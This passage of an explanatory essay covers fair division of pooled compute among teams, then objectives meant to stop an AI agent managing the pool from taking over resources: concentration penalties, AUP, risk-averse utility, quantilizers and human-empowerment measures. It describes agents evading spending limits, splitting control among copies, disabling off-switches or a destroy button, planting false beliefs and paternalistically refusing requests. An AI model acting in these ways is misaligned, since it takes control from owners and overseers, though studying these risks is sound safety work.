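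The same reasoning applies to services. *Domain Extensions of the Erlang Loss Function* (Karsten, Slikker and van Houtum, 2014) studies independent providers that turn customers away when full, such as hospital departments with intensive care beds. If a department has one bed and enough patients for two, the standard formula says it turns away 67 percent of them. Two such departments that share their beds turn away 62 percent, and three turn away 59 percent. The cost per patient keeps falling as the pool grows, so if the providers divide the total cost in proportion to the patients each one brings, no group gains by leaving. Karsten and colleagues proved that this division also works when beds are cheaper in bulk.

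Stability is less certain when customers wait instead of being turned away. *Resource pooling and cost allocation among independent service providers* (2011), by the same researchers, gives conditions under which a stable division exists and a newcomer makes nobody worse off, and shows by examples that neither is guaranteed. *On the core of cooperative queueing games* (2011) finds that most standard queueing systems have a non-empty core.

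Capacity that comes in whole units can leave the core empty. Suppose three teams each need half a server. Any two of them can share one and pay half its cost each. In a stable division, no pair would pay for more than one server, so the three together would pay for at most one and a half. They need two, so no division of the cost is stable. If two teams share a server, the third can always offer one of them a better deal. A fourth team with the same need would solve the problem, because the four teams would fill two servers.

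Members can't always check for themselves whether a division is stable. Thirty teams can form more than a billion groups, and *A stochastic programming duality approach to inventory centralization games* proves that deciding whether a given division is in the core is NP-hard even in a very simple setting. With a rule that has a general proof of stability, such as the covariance charge, each member only has to check that the operator applied the formula correctly.

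### Dividing the machines

Even with fair billing, owners need a rule for who gets machines when there aren't enough. For a single resource, many schedulers use max-min fairness, which gives every user an equal share and divides whatever a user doesn't want among the others. If three users share a cluster and one wants only 20 percent, the other two get 40 percent each.

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended max-min fairness to jobs that need several resources at once, and Mesos uses its rule. A user's dominant resource is the one it holds the largest fraction of, and that fraction is its dominant share. Whenever there is room, the scheduler gives the next task to the user with the smallest dominant share.

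In their example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of Ben's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. So each of Ann's tasks takes 2/9 of the memory, and each of Ben's takes 3/9 of the processors.

| Step | Next task | Ann's dominant share | Ben's dominant share | Still free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2/9 | 0 | 8 processors, 14 GB |
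| 2 | Ben | 2/9 | 3/9 | 5 processors, 13 GB |
| 3 | Ann | 4/9 | 3/9 | 4 processors, 9 GB |
| 4 | Ben | 4/9 | 6/9 | 1 processor, 8 GB |
| 5 | Ann | 6/9 | 6/9 | 0 processors, 4 GB |

Ann ends up with three tasks and Ben with two. The rule has four guarantees, at least when users can run fractions of a task.

| Guarantee | What it protects | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incentive: everyone does at least as well as with an equal slice of every resource | Owners, from losing by joining | Half the cluster would run 2.25 of Ann's tasks or 1.5 of Ben's |
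| Strategy-proofness: nobody gains by misstating their needs | Honest users, from those who exaggerate | If Ben claims to need 2 GB per task, he still gets two tasks |
| Envy-freeness: nobody would rather have another user's allocation | Users, from favouritism | With Ben's allocation, Ann could run only half a task |
| Pareto efficiency: nobody can get more unless someone gets less | The pool, from leaving useful capacity idle | 4 GB stay free, but there is no processor to use them with |

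Simpler rules lack some of these guarantees. One such rule adds up the fractions of each resource that a user receives and equalizes the totals across users. Ghodsi and colleagues apply it to a cluster with 70 processors and 70 gigabytes of memory, where each of one user's tasks needs 2 processors and 2 gigabytes, and each of another's needs 1 processor and 2 gigabytes. The first user gets only 43 percent of each resource and would do better with half the cluster.

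Strategy-proofness matters because users do game schedulers. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 percent of the time. Some users ran useless loops to raise their measured utilization. A scheduler that maximizes utilization can be gamed too. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and 100 gigabytes of memory, and two users' tasks each need 1 processor and 2 gigabytes. The cluster runs out of memory while half the processors are idle. A user who falsely claims 2 processors per task seems to fill the cluster, so the scheduler favours that user.

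Owners seldom contribute equal amounts. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) therefore weights each owner's share by its contribution. If Ann had supplied a third of the cluster and Ben two-thirds, their own machines would run 1.5 and 2 tasks. The weighted rule gives them 1.8 and 2.4, so both gain 20 percent. The rule also ensures that if a group of users lies, at least one of them gains nothing. But a user can sometimes lie to help an ally without losing anything. In an example with five users, one user's false claim raises another's share from 1/2 to 2/3.

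The guarantees weaken when tasks can't be split. Parkes and colleagues prove that no rule can then combine strategy-proofness, Pareto efficiency and the sharing incentive. Their proposed rule gives up strategy-proofness, so its users would need some other reason to be honest.

The same method can divide the chips that run AI models. Kube-Batch's *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* describes a job scheduler that treats GPUs as one more resource. In a cluster with 64 GPUs and 2,000 processor cores, a training job that holds 16 GPUs and 100 cores has a dominant share of 25 percent. A job that prepares data on 400 cores has a dominant share of 20 percent, so the scheduler starts its task next. But Kube-Batch calculates shares for each job, so a team could raise its total by splitting its work into more jobs. To prevent this, a pool of owners would have to calculate shares for each owner.

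### What fairness costs

*The Price of Fairness*, by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, measures how far a fair division falls short of the largest possible total benefit. If each user's benefit is its share of its dominant resource, the fair division gives Ann and Ben a total of 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. The largest possible total is about 1.45, with 4.1 tasks for Ann and 1.6 for Ben, so the fair total is about 8 percent lower. If they can run only whole tasks, no division has a larger total than the fair one, which is three tasks for Ann and two for Ben.

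When two users would benefit equally from having everything, max-min fairness reduces their total benefit by at most 11 percent. For ten such users, the loss can reach 67 percent, though a typical loss may be much smaller.

Ann and Ben could reach the larger total by starting with half the cluster each and trading at market prices. But an owner can gain by lying in this market. If Ben claims that each of his tasks needs 2 gigabytes instead of 1, he can run 1.8 tasks instead of 1.6, while Ann drops from 4.1 to 3.6. The owners may therefore have to accept a smaller total to get honest reports.

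Parkes and colleagues show that the loss can grow with the number of resources. In a cluster with 100 users, one user might need only processors and another only memory, while the other 98 need both equally. The largest total benefit is 2, which requires giving everything to the first two users. Dominant resource fairness gives every user about 1 percent of its dominant resource, for a total of 1.01. With m resources, the total can fall to about 1/m of the maximum. Every rule that guarantees the sharing incentive, envy-freeness or strategy-proofness has a worst case at least this bad.

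Both plans use all the processors and memory, so this loss doesn't come from idle machines. An optimizer that only minimized idle capacity would score both plans equally, so it wouldn't favor the one that leaves 98 users with nothing.

### Quotas that owners can reclaim

A quota gives an owner a more direct guarantee. Each of the ten teams could put 119 machines into the pool and keep the right to use 119 at any time. When a team needs fewer, the others may borrow the rest but must return them when the owner wants them back. On about one day in six, a team needs more than 119 machines and borrows the extra ones.

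In principle, the quotas don't increase the number of machines the pool needs, because a team goes short only when all 1,190 are busy. The quotas determine which team that is. If one team needs 150 machines on a day when the other nine need 119 each, that team gets only 119.

A team with 160 machines of its own could have met that need, so joining the pool means giving up some security. The guarantee also depends on how quickly borrowers return machines. If a borrower needs six hours to save its work and stop, the owner has to wait that long, and a cautious owner may stop lending. Borrowed machines therefore suit work that can stop at short notice, such as the batch jobs that Borg runs on reserved capacity.

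### Google's internal market

Owners who can sell their quotas have a reason to give up machines they don't need. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment at Google in which engineering teams received budgets and bought and sold quotas of processors, memory and disk in different clusters. Google, which had previously sold quota at fixed prices, ran six auctions over several months, with around 100 bidders and 100 resources.

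Each team listed the bundles it would accept and the most it would pay. A program then raised the price of every resource for which demand exceeded supply, until no shortages remained. For example, two clusters might each have 100 free machines, at $5 each in cluster A and $6 each in cluster B. Three teams want 50 machines each. Two of them need A, while the third can use either and chooses A because it is cheaper. Demand for A is 150 machines, so its price rises. Once it passes $6, the third team switches to B and the auction ends.

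Google set higher starting prices in crowded clusters, and teams responded as it had hoped. Most of the winning bids were for quota in underused clusters, and most of the successful offers to sell came from teams in crowded ones. Some large teams sold expensive quota and moved, while others paid a large premium to stay because moving would have taken too much engineering work. Stokely and colleagues argue that a central planner would have had to make these choices without fully knowing how much work moving would take.

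Teams also learned to predict prices. Over three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9 to 0.1 percent, but the share of trades that went through was 59, 88 and then 50 percent. Some teams began to profit from price differences between auctions, which led Google to design a stricter budgeting process. Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in utilization but give no figure. The experiment is therefore better evidence that teams respond to prices than of how much capacity a market saves.

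Such markets had a poor record elsewhere. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observe in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that researchers returned to the idea every few years but it hadn't caught on. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes auctions on two research networks, where some users couldn't accept the uncertainty of bidding. The designers let those users buy capacity immediately at a higher price.

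### Who runs the allocator?

Someone still has to measure what each team uses, apply the rule and reassign machines. Whether this operator is in effect a single controller depends on how much it gets to choose. Under dominant resource fairness, an owner who can read the list of allocations can check every decision. At step 3 in the table, for example, giving Ben a task would have broken the rule, because Ann had the smaller share. An owner could also run a copy of the program on the same records and compare the results.

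A controller is much harder to check when it can give machines to whichever team fits the best overall plan. Almost any choice could plausibly be part of a better packing, and the owners would have to solve an NP-hard problem to prove otherwise. They can limit this discretion by using a fixed rule to set each owner's share and an optimizer only to choose which machines to use. The optimizer can still pack tasks tightly, but it can't reduce anyone's share.

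Even a fixed rule leaves the operator some power. Google's teams chose their own trades, but Google gave out the budgets, set the starting prices and could add machines. An operator could also falsify the usage figures, or ignore the rule if it has administrator rights over every machine. If it can change the weights overnight, the rule doesn't protect the owners. Owners could insist on independent meters and a vote before any change. They may still want to give someone discretion in emergencies the rule doesn't cover, with a time limit and a public record of what that person did.

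### When can an owner really leave?

The right to leave protects owners when checking fails, but only if leaving is practical. A team that has put 119 machines into the pool but needs 160 to work alone would have to find another 41. If new machines take six months to arrive, the operator has little to fear from the team's threat to leave. The team also needs programs and data that work outside the pool, and people who can still run the machines after years of relying on a central operator.

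A rival pool makes leaving much easier. If five other teams already share a pool, the departing team could join them with about 125 machines, only 6 more than it has. Two pools of five need 78 more machines than one pool of ten, an increase of about 7 percent. The teams might think the extra machines are worth it to have another pool they could join.

Leaving can also be too easy. A team that could join and leave daily might belong only on its busy days, borrowing machines and never lending any. A notice period of a month or so would prevent this without trapping anyone.

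Teams inside one company can rarely withdraw from a shared pool. Google's teams could sell quota in one cluster and buy it in another, but they couldn't take machines out of the company, and Facebook eventually required every team to join its shared pool. Managers can also overrule any agreement between teams. Separate hospitals or companies that own their equipment can leave if their contract allows it, so their pool depends much more on a stable division of the savings.

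## Which objectives discourage an AI agent from taking over resources?

Allocation rules protect owners only while the agent that runs the pool has to follow them. A designer can also change the agent's objective so that taking control lowers its score. The obvious way is to subtract a penalty for concentrated control from the agent's savings, but the size of the penalty is easy to get wrong.

### A penalty on concentrated control

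The following penalty is invented for illustration. Suppose each of the ten teams controls its own machines, and an agent that manages one team can take over others. Once it controls k teams and pools their machines, it has saved 60k − 60√k machines. To measure concentration, square each party's share of control and add up the squares. Ten equal parties score 0.1, and a single controller scores 1. An agent with k teams raises the figure by (k² − k)/100, so its score is

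60k − 60√k − μ × (k² − k)/100

where μ is the weight of the penalty. Taking all ten teams saves 410 machines and raises concentration by 0.9, so a weight of 456 is just enough to stop a complete takeover from paying. At that weight, the agent does best by taking six.

| Teams the agent controls | Machines saved | Penalty at μ = 456 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 9 | 26 |
| 4 | 120 | 55 | 65 |
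| 6 | 213 | 137 | 76 |
| 8 | 310 | 255 | 55 |
| 10 | 410 | 410 | just below 0 |

The penalty is weak for early mergers because adding the second team raises concentration by only 0.02, while adding the tenth raises it by 0.18. The weight must exceed about 1,757 to ensure that no merger improves the agent's objective. A company that tested only whether the agent would seize everything might therefore choose a weight that still lets it seize more than half.

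A penalty on control doesn't have to discourage pooling. If the teams share their machines under a rule they have all accepted, each still controls a tenth, and they save the same 410 machines without incurring a penalty. The agent would score higher by proposing this than by taking over any number of teams, provided its score counts savings that don't depend on its own control. If the penalty counted shared machines as concentrated control, a weight above 1,757 would favour keeping ten separate stocks.

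Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents with a penalty on power. They defined a partner's power over an agent as the reward the agent would lose if the partner worked against it for one step. In their cooking game, the agents shared a pot in the middle, and each had a private pot farther away. The pair could make nine soups if one agent used the shared pot, but only eight if both used their private pots. Using the shared pot, however, allowed the partner to ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. The penalty reduced the agents' power over each other by more than half and their task reward by 10 percent. In another version, a wrong mixture caused an explosion that deducted 100,000 points, and the penalty removed nearly all of this risk with about the same loss of reward.

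This penalty would need changes before a company could use it to prevent takeovers. Each agent is penalized for the power that others have over it, so a lone agent could reduce its penalty by taking over machines that other teams might withhold. The company would have to penalize the agent for its power over the teams instead. Li and Dennis also warn against applying the penalty only at the start of a task, which would leave the remaining agents with no reason to avoid relying on each other in risky ways after one partner failed.

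### Fixed limits on budgets and authority

A company can also leave the score unchanged and limit what the agent can do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions two such systems for language-model agents. Progent gives each tool call only the privileges it needs, and POLAR blocks actions that would be hard to reverse. Limits like these work regardless of why the agent tries to acquire more resources. For example, a hard spending cap would have prevented most of the $6,531 cloud bill.

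A limit on an agent's resource use doesn't change its objective, so the agent still gains by getting around the limit. It might ask a colleague to raise the limit, for example, or run part of its work from someone else's account. If it has administrator rights over the system that enforces the limit, it could change the limit itself.

Several agents can also control everything together while each stays within its limit. If no agent may run more than five of the ten teams, two copies of the same agent could take five each. Concentration would be 0.5 by the measure above, but copies that pursue one goal may act as a single controller. The company could apply the limit to all copies of a model together, but this can overstate concentration. If all ten teams used the same popular model as an assistant, the company would count one controller even if each assistant followed only its own team's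 instructions.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed penalizing an agent for changing what it is able to achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could pursue every auxiliary goal afterwards and compares this with doing nothing:

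adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (total change in attainable value / total attainable value after doing nothing)

The penalty counts both increases and decreases in how much the agent could achieve on its auxiliary goals. Suppose an agent could complete 100 units of work on each of three auxiliary goals with its own machines, and 150 on each if it took a neighbour's. Taking the machines would change the total by 150 out of 300, or half. Multiplying that by λ, which was 0.67 in most of the tests, gives a penalty of about 0.34. If finishing its task earns a reward of 1, the agent would take the machines only if they increased its expected task reward by more than 0.34.

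Turner and colleagues were mainly worried about designers who specify the wrong task. An agent that stays able to pursue many random goals will probably also stay able to pursue the right one when the designers correct their mistake. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, since an agent that stays on is more able than one that is off. Penalizing gains also makes AUP relevant to takeovers.

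"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with a side effect that the agent's reward didn't mention, such as pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of, bumping into a person or disabling the agent's own off-switch. An ordinary agent caused the side effect in three of the five worlds, while an agent using the full version of AUP caused it in none. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough. The results depended heavily on the baseline that the agent compared its actions with.

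| Baseline | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| The starting state | Blocked a pallet that was already moving, and disabled its off-switch |
| What would have happened if it had never acted | Rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, then put the vase back to break |
| Doing nothing at this step | Avoided all five side effects |

Even the best of these baselines could discourage an agent from giving up control of a shared pool. Suppose an agent has run the pool during an emergency, and the company now needs its help to return control to the teams. If the agent does nothing, it keeps control. Returning control would reduce what the agent can achieve compared with doing nothing, so AUP would penalize the return as well as the original takeover.

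A very capable agent might also incur almost no penalty for a takeover, because attainable value includes whatever it could take later. A simpler version of AUP failed the off-switch test for this reason. It compared disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later, and the difference was small. Turner and colleagues solved this by having the agent imagine several steps of inaction, after which it would be off unless it had disabled the switch. But a neighbour's machines would still be there after those steps, so if the agent could take them in one step at any time, taking them now would only bring the benefit forward by one step. At the discount rate in these tests, that changes attainable value by about 0.4 percent.

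Limiting the agent's own power doesn't necessarily protect other people's. An agent could lock a neighbouring team out of machines it has no use for, and its own abilities would hardly change. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, likewise point out that attainable utility preservation (AUP) tracks the agent's ability but not bystanders' influence. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says he has no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

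Overman and Bayati (2026) add in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that AUP offers no principled way to choose the weight λ. They adapt AUP to language-model agents by raising λ after harmful actions and lowering it after safe ones. Their method should work better for frequent small errors than for a takeover, since a single takeover might leave nobody able to adjust λ.

### Goals that can be satisfied

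An agent that cares less and less about each additional resource has less reason to risk what it already has. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to have roughly this attitude to wealth:

utility = 1 − e^(−α × wealth)

The agent's utility never exceeds 1, however rich it becomes. Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar, and the agent thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over everything and will get nothing if it fails. The attempt then has an expected utility of at most 0.5. If the agent thinks people are 51 percent likely to keep a promise to pay it, an offer worth about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day. Shulman's *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* had already suggested risk aversion as a safety measure.

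A company could score saved machines in the same way. Suppose an agreement would certainly save 200 machines, while a takeover would save 400 if it succeeded and none if it failed. An agent that values every machine equally prefers the takeover if its chance of success is above 50 percent. An agent whose score is 1 − e^(−machines saved/100) prefers the takeover only if that chance is above 88 percent.

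No promised payment will satisfy an agent that thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than the company is to pay. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful systems might think this, and hopes that people will have already made useful deals with weaker ones. Some of those weaker systems could reveal that their goals are wrong, or help to align their successors.

Too much risk aversion can leave small takeovers attractive even when it prevents the largest ones, as the concentration penalty can. With α at 0.01, the agent prefers a 51 percent chance of the $394 to a 99 percent chance of stealing $10. With α at 0.1, it would steal the $10.

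A satisfiable goal also doesn't limit the number of agents. If a thousand copies are each content with 100 machines and care only about their own, together they will want 100,000. Forethought discusses the same uncertainty about payments. If copies care about each other's wealth as much as their own, paying one is enough, but if they don't care at all, each needs its own payment. Forethought recommends paying every copy because the sums are small. Training also may not reliably make agents content with a limited amount. In *risk averse ais*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the proposal's authors is unsure that it would work for superintelligent systems but thinks the chance is high enough to make it worth pursuing.

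### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how hard an agent optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with an agent that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a range of actions that people trust, such as the plans human administrators usually make. It ranks them by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so no action can be more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the trusted actions.

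Suppose administrators' ordinary plans save 100 machines on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and one plan in 10,000 is a takeover.

| Method | Average saving from ordinary plans | Highest possible chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the administrators | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Pick from the top 10% | 135 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pick from the top 1% | 153 | 1 in 100 |

As q shrinks, the agent becomes more efficient, but the protection against takeovers weakens quickly. Even with q at 10 percent, an agent that chose 1,000 plans independently could have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one takeover plan. A quantilizer therefore suits rare, important decisions better than constant scheduling.

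*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and asks where the trusted heap comes from. If administrators often borrow colleagues' machines without asking, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of their actions might do so up to 1/q times as often. Forethought also regards how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. Settling for less than the best plan does not necessarily remove the incentive to seek power either, since Turner extended his theorems on power-seeking from optimal agents to many other decision procedures.

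### Objectives that value people's power

An alternative to limiting the agent is to reward it for increasing what people can do. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) describes an assistant that increases a person's control over their surroundings without guessing their goal, and reports a test with users on a simulated remote-control task. But when several people share a space, helping one can hurt another.

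Yang and colleagues tested assistants in small grid worlds where each assistant helped a user while a bystander pursued its own goals. Depending on its objective and abilities, an assistant left the bystander with less control than a randomly acting assistant did in 27 to 96 percent of random layouts. The highest and lowest rates both came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander. The one that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's control in 96 percent of layouts, perhaps because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The one that increased the user's general control reduced the bystander's control in only 27 percent, so giving an assistant more abilities didn't always make it worse for bystanders.

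*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that covers everyone affected. The agent considers many goals a person might have and estimates the chance that the person could achieve each one. It then squares these chances, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of eight goals has a power of 3 bits. Squaring favours reliability, so two goals that are certain to be achievable give 1 bit, while four goals with a half chance each give 0 bits. The power-seeking theorems, by contrast, measure the agent's own power, averaged over its possible goals.

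The agent combines people's power by adding up 2^(−ξ × power) for each person, and it tries to keep this sum low. A higher ξ penalizes inequality more. If ξ is 1 and everyone's options are certain, each person adds 1 divided by their number of options. For two people with ten options each, the sum is 0.2. If one has fifteen and the other five, the sum is 0.27, which is worse even though the total number of options is the same.

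This form also protects a person's last choice. If two people have two options each, the sum is 1. Leaving one of them with a single option raises that person's part alone to 1, so no gain to the other can compensate, though gains to two other people could. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive how strong the protection has to be. For one of ten people to keep their last choice whatever the other nine would gain, ξ must be at least 3.32.

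The agent would usually divide resources equally, unless the benefit comes in large steps. Suppose two teams share 100 machines, and each has one project that needs 80. With 50 machines each, neither team can run its project, and the sum is 2. If one team gets 80, it can choose whether to run its project, and the sum falls to 1.5, so the agent prefers the unequal split. Fair-share rules can give each owner a firmer guarantee, because they don't let the agent reduce one owner's options to increase another's.

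Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a grid world where a locked door separated a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it wasn't told what that goal was. The test had only one person and no resource that the agent might benefit from keeping, so it provides little evidence about takeovers.

People's measured power can even rise when they lose control. Suppose each of the ten teams can choose among 8 projects with its own machines. If the agent ran everything and obeyed requests, each team could choose among 16, but if the agent then failed, each would have only one. In the simplest version of the formula, with ξ at 1, the agent would favour taking over if it estimated its chance of failure at less than about 7 percent. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume that it might start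 acting at random, or even acting to reduce people's power. This would discourage it from making people dependent on it, but the designer has to choose the probability of failure that the agent assumes.

Protecting people's options can also become paternalism. The agent might withhold something useful because a person could harm themselves with it, or ask for confirmation before obeying. For a patient person who makes mistakes 10 percent of the time, asking once scores better under the formula in the 2026 paper, raising the chance of getting what they want, slightly discounted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. That seems reasonable, but the agent might also refuse a team's request to sell its last machines because the team would have fewer options afterwards.

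The agent would probably let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed the button. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since the agent would cause them only when they increased total human power by this measure. But people who disagreed with the measure could find it hard to change if the agent controlled the button.

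### How much efficiency do these objectives give up?

The effect of discouraging control on an agent's reward varies widely between tests. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in a large game based on patterns of living and dead cells. On one task, at AUP's default setting, the agent earned 98 percent of an ordinary agent's reward with just over half the side effects. On a harder task, it earned 11 percent more than the ordinary agent with 39 percent of the side effects, perhaps because the penalty helped it learn. On another, it earned less than the ordinary agent and still caused 63 percent of the side effects. When the researchers made the penalty much larger, the agent stopped moving.

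An assistant that protects bystanders seems to help the user less. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the user's and the bystander's control equally. In the 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had reduced the bystander's control, the new objective increased the bystander's control in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less. The researchers also note that there is no obviously correct way to weigh the two people against each other.

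In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind argues that making an agent optimize less strongly weakens all of its planning, including the useful parts, and doubts that the benefit would justify this loss. Forethought is more optimistic about risk aversion, because an agent that cares little about extra wealth can still work hard for modest pay. At 10 cents a day, the wage would be about 0.1 percent of what leading companies charge for their best models. The 10-cent figure is a calculation, and the wage would have to be higher if the agent were less risk-averse or trusted people less.

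A fixed limit on control can require few extra machines if it allows fairly large pools. With a limit of five teams per agent, the company would need only about 7 percent more machines, as with the two rival pools in the last section. If the teams can pool everything under a shared rule, the company doesn't need even those extra machines. It gives up only the savings a central controller could have added beyond ordinary sharing, which are probably small.
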